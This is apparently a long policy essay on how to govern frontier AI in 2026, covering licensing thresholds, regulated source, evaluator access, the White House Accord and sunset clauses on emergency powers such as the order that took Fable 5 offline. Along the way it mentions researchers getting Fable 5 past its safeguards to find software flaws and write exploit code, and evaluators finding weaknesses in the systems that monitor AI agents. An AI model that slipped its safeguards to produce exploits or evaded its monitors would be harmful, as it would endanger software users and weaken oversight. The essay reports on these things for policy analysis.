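Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would spare most small developers. Rep. Obernolte's office quotes a sponsor of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, as saying that it too would cover only a handful of companies and leave startups alone. But a developer that spent $900 million a year on research and had little revenue would fall outside Anthropic's rules, whatever its model could do. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that lawmakers may eventually need a capability threshold instead.

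Established companies may also shape the tests. They employ many of the people who understand frontier models, so regulators will need their help. Even an honest expert from a closed laboratory may design a test around safeguards that open developers cannot use. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) says that exempting smaller developers is the right structure, but that AI laboratories should not set the thresholds alone.

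Critics were suspicious of regulatory capture before Anthropic made its proposal. When Sam Altman called for a licensing agency in 2023, libertarian writers quickly opposed it. In a paper on FDA-style approval for frontier AI, Carpenter (2024) says these critics may be right, but thinks people need to work out what such a regime would involve before judging the idea. When Amodei's essay appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

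The third cause is dependence on the government's goodwill. American developers experienced this in the summer of 2026, even without a licensing law. After the order that took Fable 5 offline, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. *What Should Be Done*, an essay on Hyperdimensional, describes this as a licensing regime in practice and says that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

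The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, made the same complaint in July. By then Fable 5 had returned with new guardrails that switched users to a weaker model more often, but nobody outside knew what had made it too dangerous or, later, safe enough. A company in that position has a strong incentive to avoid annoying officials. Cato also considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed, so it would not accept a formal licence as the solution. Still, a licence with written criteria would be less arbitrary than what developers faced that summer.

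### Evidence from airlines and medicines

American aviation shows that the kind of licence matters. From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between which cities, and at what fares. An applicant had to show that the public needed its service, and existing airlines could argue at the hearing that it did not. The board admitted no new major national airline in that time, and mergers cut the original sixteen to about ten. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside its control, and they often charged around half the regulated fares for similar distances.

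Congress began dismantling these controls in 1978 but kept the FAA's safety certification. New airlines entered, and average fares fell after adjusting for inflation. This suggests that a safety test alone need not keep new companies out, but letting officials decide whether the market needs another company probably will. An AI licensing law should therefore forbid the regulator from considering how many developers already exist. Even that would not guarantee competition, since later mergers left four airlines with most American domestic traffic.

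Frontier developers may be more like aircraft makers than airlines, though. An airline can buy a plane that someone else has certified, but a developer has to build its own model and get it through the tests. Boeing and Airbus dominate the market for large passenger jets, mainly because developing a new design costs billions of dollars.

Boeing's history also shows that a company's influence over tests can make a product less safe. The FAA let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation found that the FAA had delegated too much to the company.

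Medicines offer better evidence on prices. In 2019, FDA economists compared the prices of generic drugs, which are copies of existing medicines, with the brands' prices before the generics arrived.

| Number of generic producers | How far the generic price was below the earlier brand price |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39 percent |
| 2 | 54 percent |
| 4 | 79 percent |
| 6 or more | More than 95 percent |

AI models are not interchangeable the way generic copies of a drug are, so the figures for AI would probably differ. But the pattern suggests that customers could pay considerably more with two licensed developers than with six.

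Approval also takes time. Amodei himself complains that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory process, and he wants faster approval for medicines that AI helps discover. Even a twelve-month review could make a new AI model obsolete before its developer could sell it, because open models are less than a year behind closed ones.

### Which remedies would help?

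Published criteria, a deadline for each decision and a quick appeal would reduce the government's discretion, as they did for film censorship, but they would not be enough if officials could block a model under a different law. The government shut down Fable 5 through export controls, and according to the Cato Institute, nobody in the industry had expected that those could apply. The protections in Anthropic's framework would bind the new agency, but a president could still use export controls. To prevent this, Congress would have to make the licensing law the only way to block a model on safety grounds, or attach the same protections to the other laws.

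Public money could reduce the burden on new companies. Anthropic suggests that government or a pooled industry fund pay for evaluators, mainly to keep them independent of the companies they assess. If companies paid into the pool in proportion to their revenue, new developers could also afford the tests.

A licence could also require developers to serve customers on equal terms. Otherwise, a developer might refuse to supply a business that competed with it or a newspaper that criticised it, and those customers might be unable to legally get an equally strong model elsewhere. But developers sometimes have good safety reasons to refuse a customer.

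Congress has dealt with a similar problem in medicine. A company that wants to make a generic drug needs samples of the original for its tests, and some brand manufacturers refused to sell them, citing safety rules that restricted distribution. Under a 2019 law, the generic company can sue for the samples. If the drug is subject to those safety restrictions, the FDA first decides whether the company can handle it safely. An AI regulator could likewise decide which customers are safe to supply, so that developers could not use safety as an excuse to turn away rivals.

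Antitrust enforcement would have to continue alongside the licences. A regulator that checks whether models could help someone make biological weapons has no particular skill in spotting price fixing, and a licence should not protect companies that fix prices. Competition authorities would also need to watch mergers, since a struggling licence holder might sell itself to a larger one.

### Sharing code among licence holders

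A proposal called "regulated source" would require licence holders to share their code and technical knowledge as well as their services. A public body would set standards for organisations and for uses of AI, and anyone who met them, but nobody else, would get access to the others' code and knowledge. Companies would have less reason to race, because their discoveries would soon reach their competitors.

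Regulated source is partly modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. But the agency cannot force private companies to hand over their technology, so regulated source would need a much stronger body.

Critics object that regulated source would centralize AI more than ordinary closed development does. Today anyone with enough money can build a closed system and decide who may use it, but under regulated source they would first need permission. Some consider it nationalization under another name. Supporters reply that more organizations would have the best technology, because a university that met the standard would receive it without spending billions. They would also include academics and civil society groups in the regulator and let people challenge it in court.

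Both sides are partly right, because fewer people could decide to build a frontier model but more could hold one. The outcome would depend on how strict the standard was. If only the present leaders could meet it, they would share with one another and everyone else would fall further behind.

A lower standard would spread power more widely but make theft more likely. Suppose each member has a 2 percent chance of leaking the shared model in a given year, independently of the others. With n members, the chance of at least one leak is

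1 − 0.98ⁿ

That puts the chance of a leak at about 10 percent a year with five members and 33 percent with twenty. A single leak would turn regulated source into open release. Because the companies would share code, a fault in one company's system could also appear in all of them at once.

### Would licensed companies check one another?

Licensed developers would have some reason to watch each other. A company that spent heavily on safety would want the regulator to catch a competitor that did not, and its engineers could test the competitor's public models.

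The leading developers already disagree about how far the law should go. OpenAI published its own federal framework eight days before Anthropic's, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a deployment. OpenAI and Anthropic also split over the July letter on open weights. Yet both had warned policymakers about powerful open models, and the big developers together sought an antitrust exemption. On this limited evidence, the leading companies cooperate more readily against outside threats than on how strictly the law should treat them. Licensing would strengthen their shared interest in keeping competitors out, because every new licence holder would take customers from the existing ones.

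Several licence holders could still limit one another's power over customers. If one raised its prices or cut off a business, another could serve those customers instead. A cartel would need nearly all the licence holders to cooperate.

Several licensed companies would be a weaker check than a single one on a government that wanted help with something unlawful, such as mass surveillance of its opponents, because the government would need only one of them to agree. Suppose each company has an 80 percent chance of refusing, and each decides independently. With one company, the chance of refusal is 80 percent. With four, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. However, a company that refused could also warn the public.

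A company is more likely to refuse if it doesn't expect to lose its licence for doing so. Anthropic's rule of equal treatment would help, because the agency could not penalise a developer for anything unrelated to the risks and capabilities of its models. The government could still give the contract to a competitor, along with the money to build a stronger model.

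## Who should decide that a threshold has been crossed?

Capability rules, if-then commitments and licences all depend on a trigger, the finding or decision that brings the rule into force. Whoever controls the trigger largely controls the rule, because they can ignore a dangerous model, which supporters of centralization fear, or block a harmless one to help a favoured company, which supporters of decentralization fear.

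People acting in good faith can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. One example comes from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

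### Developers and government agencies

Today, developers themselves decide whether most thresholds have been crossed. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its Astra model's development after its own tests put the model past a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating machine-learning research as not reached. FutureSearch estimates a chance of about 31 percent that Google will report crossing one of these thresholds before the end of 2027, which is partly a forecast of what Google will choose to report.

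A developer knows its models best and can stop work within hours, but it loses money by stopping. Outsiders can criticise its reasoning but not overrule it. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about how people used its models, but METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size and framing, among other problems.

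A government agency has no sales to lose, and it can compel a company to obey. The June 2026 framework lets the director of the National Security Agency decide whether a threshold has been crossed. But an agency's willingness to act can change with politics. In June the US government forced Anthropic's newest models off the market, and in September President Trump said that AI companies should police themselves.

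### Private regulators that compete

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed private regulators as a third holder. In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcomes it wants, as measurable targets or broad principles, and licenses private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits. AI developers must buy regulatory services from one of them but can choose which. The private regulator turns the government's outcomes into technical requirements and supervises its clients directly, while the government checks that the regulator achieves the outcomes.

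For example, the government might require that a novice with a model be no more likely to make a dangerous virus than a novice with a search engine. One private regulator might rely on laboratory trials, and another might monitor users' requests. The developer could choose the cheaper or less intrusive method, as long as it met the standard.

Developers who can choose their regulator may choose the most lenient one. To prevent this, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that private regulators compete on cost and method but not on how well they protect the public. Each regulator would have to show that it achieves the required outcomes or lose its licence. This works only if the government has enough expertise to judge the results and the threat of losing the licence is realistic.

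A simple calculation shows how realistic. Leniency is a bad bet for a private regulator if

yearly chance of losing the licence × value of the licence > yearly gain from leniency

Suppose a regulator's licence is worth $300 million and going easy on developers would bring in another $10 million a year. To deter this, the government would need a better than 3.3 percent chance each year of catching the regulator and revoking its licence.

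To check whether a private regulator is enforcing the legal limit on risk, the government would have to look for signs that appear before a disaster, perhaps by hiring experts to attack a sample of approved models. A lax regulator could go years without a catastrophe. If the law permits a catastrophe risk of 1 in 1,000 a year and the regulator tolerates 1 in 100, the chance of ten years without one is still about 90 percent. Testing the models would require much of the technical skill whose scarcity makes private regulators attractive, although judging a result is usually easier than inventing the method.

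The threat of losing a licence is also weaker if there are only two or three private regulators. Revoking one regulator's licence could leave several developers unsupervised, so officials might hesitate to do it.

### Amodei's two essays

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing three steps:

1. Companies give embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with lasting access, roughly the access an employee has.
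2. Democratic governments and the industry work together to govern the pace of AI development.
3. The US seeks coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

Evaluators would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei regarded this as the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and he committed Anthropic to it regardless of what its competitors did. On the third step, he later welcomed the White House's move to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, though a hotline doesn't settle who decides that either country's developers must stop.

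Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned to legislation in November and outlined five principles for a law. It would:

- require developers to assess the risks of their models
- provide for tests and audits
- place embedded evaluators inside companies
- cap the speed of development so that AI never reaches full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human help
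- govern the pace of the frontier as a whole

Writing the third principle into law would make embedded evaluators compulsory. The last two principles would create new triggers, since somebody would have to judge when AI was improving itself too quickly or when the whole field needed to slow down. Amodei still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, which leaves that decision with Anthropic.

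### The White House Accord

On 29 September, between the two essays, Trump and six company leaders signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia.

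Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and guard against unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
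4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text leaves open turning the measures into law later. Trump called the accord morally binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

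For now, the accord leaves the company to decide whether a threshold has been crossed. The outside auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and no public authority has to act on the report. The committee could still matter if its members were willing to overrule the chief executive, but they also owe loyalty to shareholders who want a faster release.

### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

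Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October. Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially.

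METR is funded by donations. It accepts no money from AI companies or from employees of frontier developers, but the companies give it significant free use of their models. Accenture, by contrast, earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. According to METR's *Updates*, METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should see or how they should report.

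*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can, however, remove confidential information from METR's reports. The first large test of these terms was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe how they affected its findings.

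Anthropic's reason is plausible, since publishing a way to speed up AI research could intensify the race. But withholding it means readers must trust METR's judgement on the question where they most need to see the evidence.

OpenAI chose narrower terms in the agreements it signed in November with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the agreements fell short of Sam Altman's September promise of employee-level access. Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models, training data and records.

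Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so. If an employee warned of a cover-up and Apollo couldn't establish it independently, the public might therefore learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

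The evaluators' announced roles don't include the power to stop a training run or block a release. Evaluators can embarrass a company into stopping, or give its board, its staff or a regulator a reason to act. Under Anthropic's proposed licensing framework, an agency could block a model based on an evaluator's finding, so the evaluator would partly control whether the legal conditions for blocking it were met.

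### Should the leading company design its own restraint?

The political communication scholar Dave Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but objects to letting him design the system. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf thinks every part of the September plan would benefit the company, and that Anthropic could revise any part that got in its way.

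Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the law requires them and the government can impose heavy fines. He finds a closer parallel in Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain Enron, an energy company that hid its debts and collapsed in 2001. He also expects that evaluators will either earn industry salaries from people invested in Anthropic or earn far less and eventually apply for jobs there.

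Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

METR's donations weaken the point about pay. Karpf mentions entry-level jobs at Anthropic paying around $400,000. At that salary, a team of six would cost $2.4 million a year, which METR could easily afford. Teams of 20 at six companies would cost $48 million a year, so the $71 million would last about 18 months. METR could not match the eight- or nine-figure packages that Karpf says competitors offer top engineers.

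The best reply to Karpf is that a government could not yet write a good rule without the knowledge that evaluators are gathering. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, and that there is no settled method for measuring the risk of losing control. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote the essay in her own name, wants evaluators to investigate open questions and publish as much evidence as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators too, which would make it harder for companies to hire friendly ones.

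Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for access during development. Testing only the finished model could not have caught problems like the one behind the July break-in at Hugging Face, because they arose much earlier. Dangerous behaviour may also appear while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Even a regulator with full legal powers would miss both if it saw only finished models.

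The record so far partly supports this reply. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, and its staff found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. That is more than Arthur Andersen did for Enron's investors. But the October redactions show that the arrangement is still far from the transparency Cotra wants.

Amodei also concedes part of Karpf's argument in his November principles, which would write embedded evaluators into law. The remaining dispute is over who writes the details. Anthropic can help legislators understand its models without choosing its own evaluators, deciding what they may publish, or keeping the right to dismiss them.

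### Requiring several bodies to agree

Congress could also divide the decision among several bodies, such as a government agency, a licensed evaluator and a panel of scientists. The effect depends on how many must agree. Suppose each body, judging independently, misses 20 percent of dangerous models and wrongly objects to 10 percent of safe ones.

| Bodies needed to block a model | Dangerous models missed | Safe models blocked |
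|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.8 percent | 27.1 percent |
| Two of three | 10.4 percent | 2.8 percent |
| All three | 48.8 percent | 0.1 percent |

The centralizing camp would prefer to let any one of the three bodies block a model, while the decentralizing camp would prefer to require all three to agree. Requiring two of the three makes it less likely than with a single body that a model is blocked when it hasn't crossed the threshold, or allowed when it has.

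These figures assume that the bodies make their mistakes independently. If all three rely on evidence that the developer selected, they may all miss the same danger. At least one therefore needs its own access to the evidence, perhaps supported by cryptographic checks. The developer should not be one of the three, because it would then need only one ally to prevent a block, and the president should not appoint two of them.

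### If the other side held office

Each camp might accept a strong agency while its allies ran the government, so a better test of any arrangement is how it would work with that camp's opponents in power.

| Who controls the trigger | Under a government that dislikes AI rules | Under a government that wants tight control |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Careless developers carry on | Officials can pressure developers in private |
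| One agency | It may never act | It can block critics and favour allies |
| Licensed private regulators | Officials set weak outcomes and tolerate leniency | Officials license only regulators they like |
| Two of three separate bodies | The other two can still block a model | Officials need another body to agree |

The centralizing camp would find a two-of-three rule easiest to trust if the evaluator had a legal right of access and its own funding, so that a hostile government could not silence it by failing to provide either. The decentralizing camp would also need public criteria and a quick appeal to a court, in case the same interests captured two of the bodies. A legislature could still repeal the arrangement, but it would have to do so openly.

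Neither camp could rely on the three bodies if a developer hid its strongest model from them. Embedded evaluators could help with this problem, which gives the decentralizing camp its own reason to want them. For that purpose, the evaluators would need permission to investigate and report how executives and government customers were using an unreleased model, even if the model was behaving as its developer intended.

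## Can emergency powers over AI be made to expire?

A government that believes an attack is imminent will want emergency powers, which let officials skip the procedures that normally restrain them, such as waiting for several bodies to test a model and compare their findings. These powers might let officials order a company to switch off a model, bar some customers from using it, halt a training run or take over data centres. Buterin has even suggested a temporary worldwide cut in computing power.

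American officials already hold some powers of this kind. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists the most promising ones, including export regulations and the Defense Production Act (DPA), a law from the Korean War. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the DPA lets the president put government orders ahead of others, make companies accept contracts, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities". The allocation power could arguably cover data centres, although presidents have barely used it since the 1950s. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to obtain Anthropic's technology on the Pentagon's terms, after the company refused to allow its use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

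A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless somebody renews it. It could make emergency powers acceptable to both sides, because those who favor centralized control would get fast action against a dangerous model and those who favor decentralized control would get an assurance that the government's control was temporary.

### What ends on the date

Suppose Congress let the president shut down data centres in an emergency. It could make the whole law expire in 2029, after which nobody could order a shutdown until Congress passed the law again. Or it could make the law permanent but have each shutdown end after 30 days. The president would have to renew a shutdown to continue it, and could order another one later.

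Congress might instead require only a review, such as a report or a debate every six months. This is much weaker than an expiry date, because the shutdown would continue even if the review never happened.

### The record outside AI

Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice renewing it. Congress must also meet every six months to consider ending it, but ignored this duty for decades. Presidents have found renewal easy. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and by November 2024 presidents had renewed it 45 times. Around 40 emergencies were in force at that point.

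Congress can rarely end an emergency against the president's wishes. The 1976 Act let it do so without the president's signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling invalidated that method, and Congress replaced it with a resolution the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency Donald Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, the Senate by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

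The Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire in December 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of them permanent in March 2006. It kept an end date for the other two, on roving wiretaps and business records, and later extended them several times, along with a 2004 provision on terrorism suspects not known to belong to a group.

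All three lapsed on 1 June 2015. Congress restored them the next day, in a law that also stopped the government from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. They lapsed again in March 2020, when the two houses could not agree on a new version, and Congress had still not restored them five years later. Investigators could still use them in cases that had begun before they lapsed.

The DPA has had an expiry date from the start, though a few provisions are exempt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 reauthorisations since 1950. It records two lapses in the past 40 years, one of about ten months from October 1990 and one in the autumn of 2025.

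Some emergency powers under the same Act did end on time. In 1953, Congress renewed three of the Act's seven parts and let the other four expire. Those four had allowed the president to requisition private property, control prices and wages, settle labour disputes, and restrict consumer and property loans. The requisition power, which is the one most like a right to seize data centres, did expire, but the Korean War, for which it had been created, was ending too.

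A president can also replace an expired law with another power. When the Export Administration Act lapsed in August 2001, George W. Bush declared a national emergency and used a different law to keep the act's regulations in force. Presidents renewed that emergency every year, and in 2018 Congress passed a permanent export law, which the government used against Fable 5.

### Why the date matters less than the vote

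If a power has the same chance, p, of renewal at each deadline, its chance of surviving n deadlines is pⁿ.

| Chance of renewal each year | Survives 5 renewals | Survives 10 renewals | Survives 45 renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 3 percent | 0.1 percent | Almost zero |
| 90 percent | 59 percent | 35 percent | 0.9 percent |
| 99 percent | 95 percent | 90 percent | 64 percent |

The Iran emergency is an extreme case, but its 45 renewals would be very unlikely if each had only a 90 percent chance. A yearly deadline does little when renewal is almost certain, so designers of a sunset clause need to think about what would make renewal fail.

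Whether emergency powers expire depends heavily on what happens if nobody acts. Congress needed two thirds of both houses to end the border wall emergency over Trump's veto. If the emergency had instead needed the approval of both houses to continue, the Senate's 59 to 41 vote against it would have ended it.

The size of the required majority matters for the same reason. If 58 percent of legislators steadily support a power, they will renew it every time a simple majority is enough, but it will expire the first time renewal requires 60 percent.

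Legislators also need to be able to vote against renewal without causing other harm. In September 2026 Congress was considering a new expiry date for a law on sharing information about cyberattacks. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the extension to 11 December was part of a bill to keep the government funded. The House passed the bill by 370 to 48 (Edwards, 2026, *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*). Members who wanted the cyber law to lapse would have had to vote against funding the government.

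New evidence can change what happens when a power is due to expire, even if the rules stay the same. In May 2011 Congress extended the Patriot Act's business-records power for four years. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was using it to collect phone records in bulk. A federal oversight board then found no case involving a threat to the US in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. At the next deadline, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection.

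Research gives sunset clauses qualified support. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen, in *Temporary Legislation* (2007), favours expiring laws as the usual response to newly recognised risks, because legislators can learn more before they vote again. But a review takes time and may change little. Richard Kearney surveyed American states in 1990 and found that 36 had adopted sunset laws for public agencies, and that about a dozen of them had since repealed or suspended those laws.

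Frazier (2026) argues in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* that AI laws should combine sunset clauses with requirements to gather data on whether the laws work. Emergency powers need both even more than ordinary laws do, because officials may hold most of the evidence and have a reason to keep it secret.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

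At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the form of an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that those letters concerned specific buyers. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, anywhere in the world.

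Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The 2018 export law allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation also lets officials require a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick's order applied to citizens of every foreign country, including allies.

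It is also unclear whether someone who queries a model remotely has received an export. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the House had passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the order's legal backing novel and uncertain.

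The licence requirement had no expiry date. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed the licence "until further notice" and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The yearly deadline in the National Emergencies Act did not apply because he used a permanent export law without declaring a national emergency.

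Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the order did little to hinder attackers, because they could use other models instead.

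Congress had no formal role. On 18 June, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what evidence he had, what criteria and timeline he would use to restore access, and who would decide. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. He also said the government had based the order on its own assessment of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported.

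Lutnick relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June he let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time.

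No court ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The threat of another order remains. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary review process in the June executive order.

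### What makes AI different from a war

Most wars end, but an AI model that can break into a bank today will still be able to next year, so an official who wants to renew a restriction can always truthfully say that the danger remains. Yet the restriction may achieve less over time, because open models tend to match the hacking abilities of closed ones within months. Legislators should ask whether the restriction still reduces the risk, given what attackers can already use.

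If the restriction still helps after several renewals, the danger is no longer an emergency. Congress can address it through an ordinary law with published criteria and the usual appeals.

The effects of a power can also continue after it ends. During the DPA's lapse in 2025, agencies could not make new awards, but contractors generally kept working on those already funded, according to Inside Government Contracts. An AI emergency could leave more lasting effects if officials kept a copy of a model's weights, or if a company lost its customers to a competitor during a shutdown. Anthropic's commitments to the government also outlasted the June order.

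If an order against publishing dangerous model weights lapsed for a day, the developer could publish them and nobody could take them back. Investigators lost little, by comparison, when their surveillance powers lapsed for a day in 2015. Supporters of centralized control therefore have a good reason to dislike a clause under which a missed vote ends every restriction at once.

Advocates of decentralization worry that a president with sole access to the best models could use them against opponents, which would make each renewal of the emergency powers easier to win than the last.

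Suppose the chance that renewal fails is 10 percent at the first deadline and halves at each later one. The power would have about an 81 percent chance of surviving ten renewals, and about the same chance of never ending. If the chance of failure stayed at 10 percent, the power would have only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten renewals. When the chance halves, more than half of the chance of ending the power comes at the first deadline, so that deadline should arrive before officials have had time to benefit from the power.

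Rozenshtein quotes the former military appeals judge James Baker, who observes that the possibility of the government using a law can be enough to get a company to cooperate. A sunset clause on each order does nothing to reduce this pressure if officials can always issue another one.

### A design for powers that end

A better emergency law would let the president restrict only a named model or data centre, and only after finding in writing that it could help cause mass deaths or disable critical infrastructure. The finding would have to explain why weaker measures would fail and why attackers could not get the same help from other models. Two of three independent bodies would have to confirm the finding within a few days. In June, this rule would have required the government to answer Anthropic's evidence about weaker models.

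The order would then need more support each time Congress renewed it.

| Stage | Longest term | Approval needed in each house | Share of one house that could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 14 days | None | None |
| First renewal | 60 days | More than 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Second renewal | 60 days | 60 percent | Just over 40 percent |
| Later renewals | 60 days each | 70 percent | Just over 30 percent |

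South Africa's constitution has a milder version of this. A state of emergency there lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority and later ones need 60 percent. In 2004, the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed raising the required majority more steeply, to 60, 70 and then 80 percent.

With a 14-day limit, the order against Fable 5 would have ended on 26 June unless Congress had approved it. Each renewal would need its own recorded vote, separate from any spending bill. Officials would have to publish evidence of what the restriction had achieved and give secret details to members of Congress in private.

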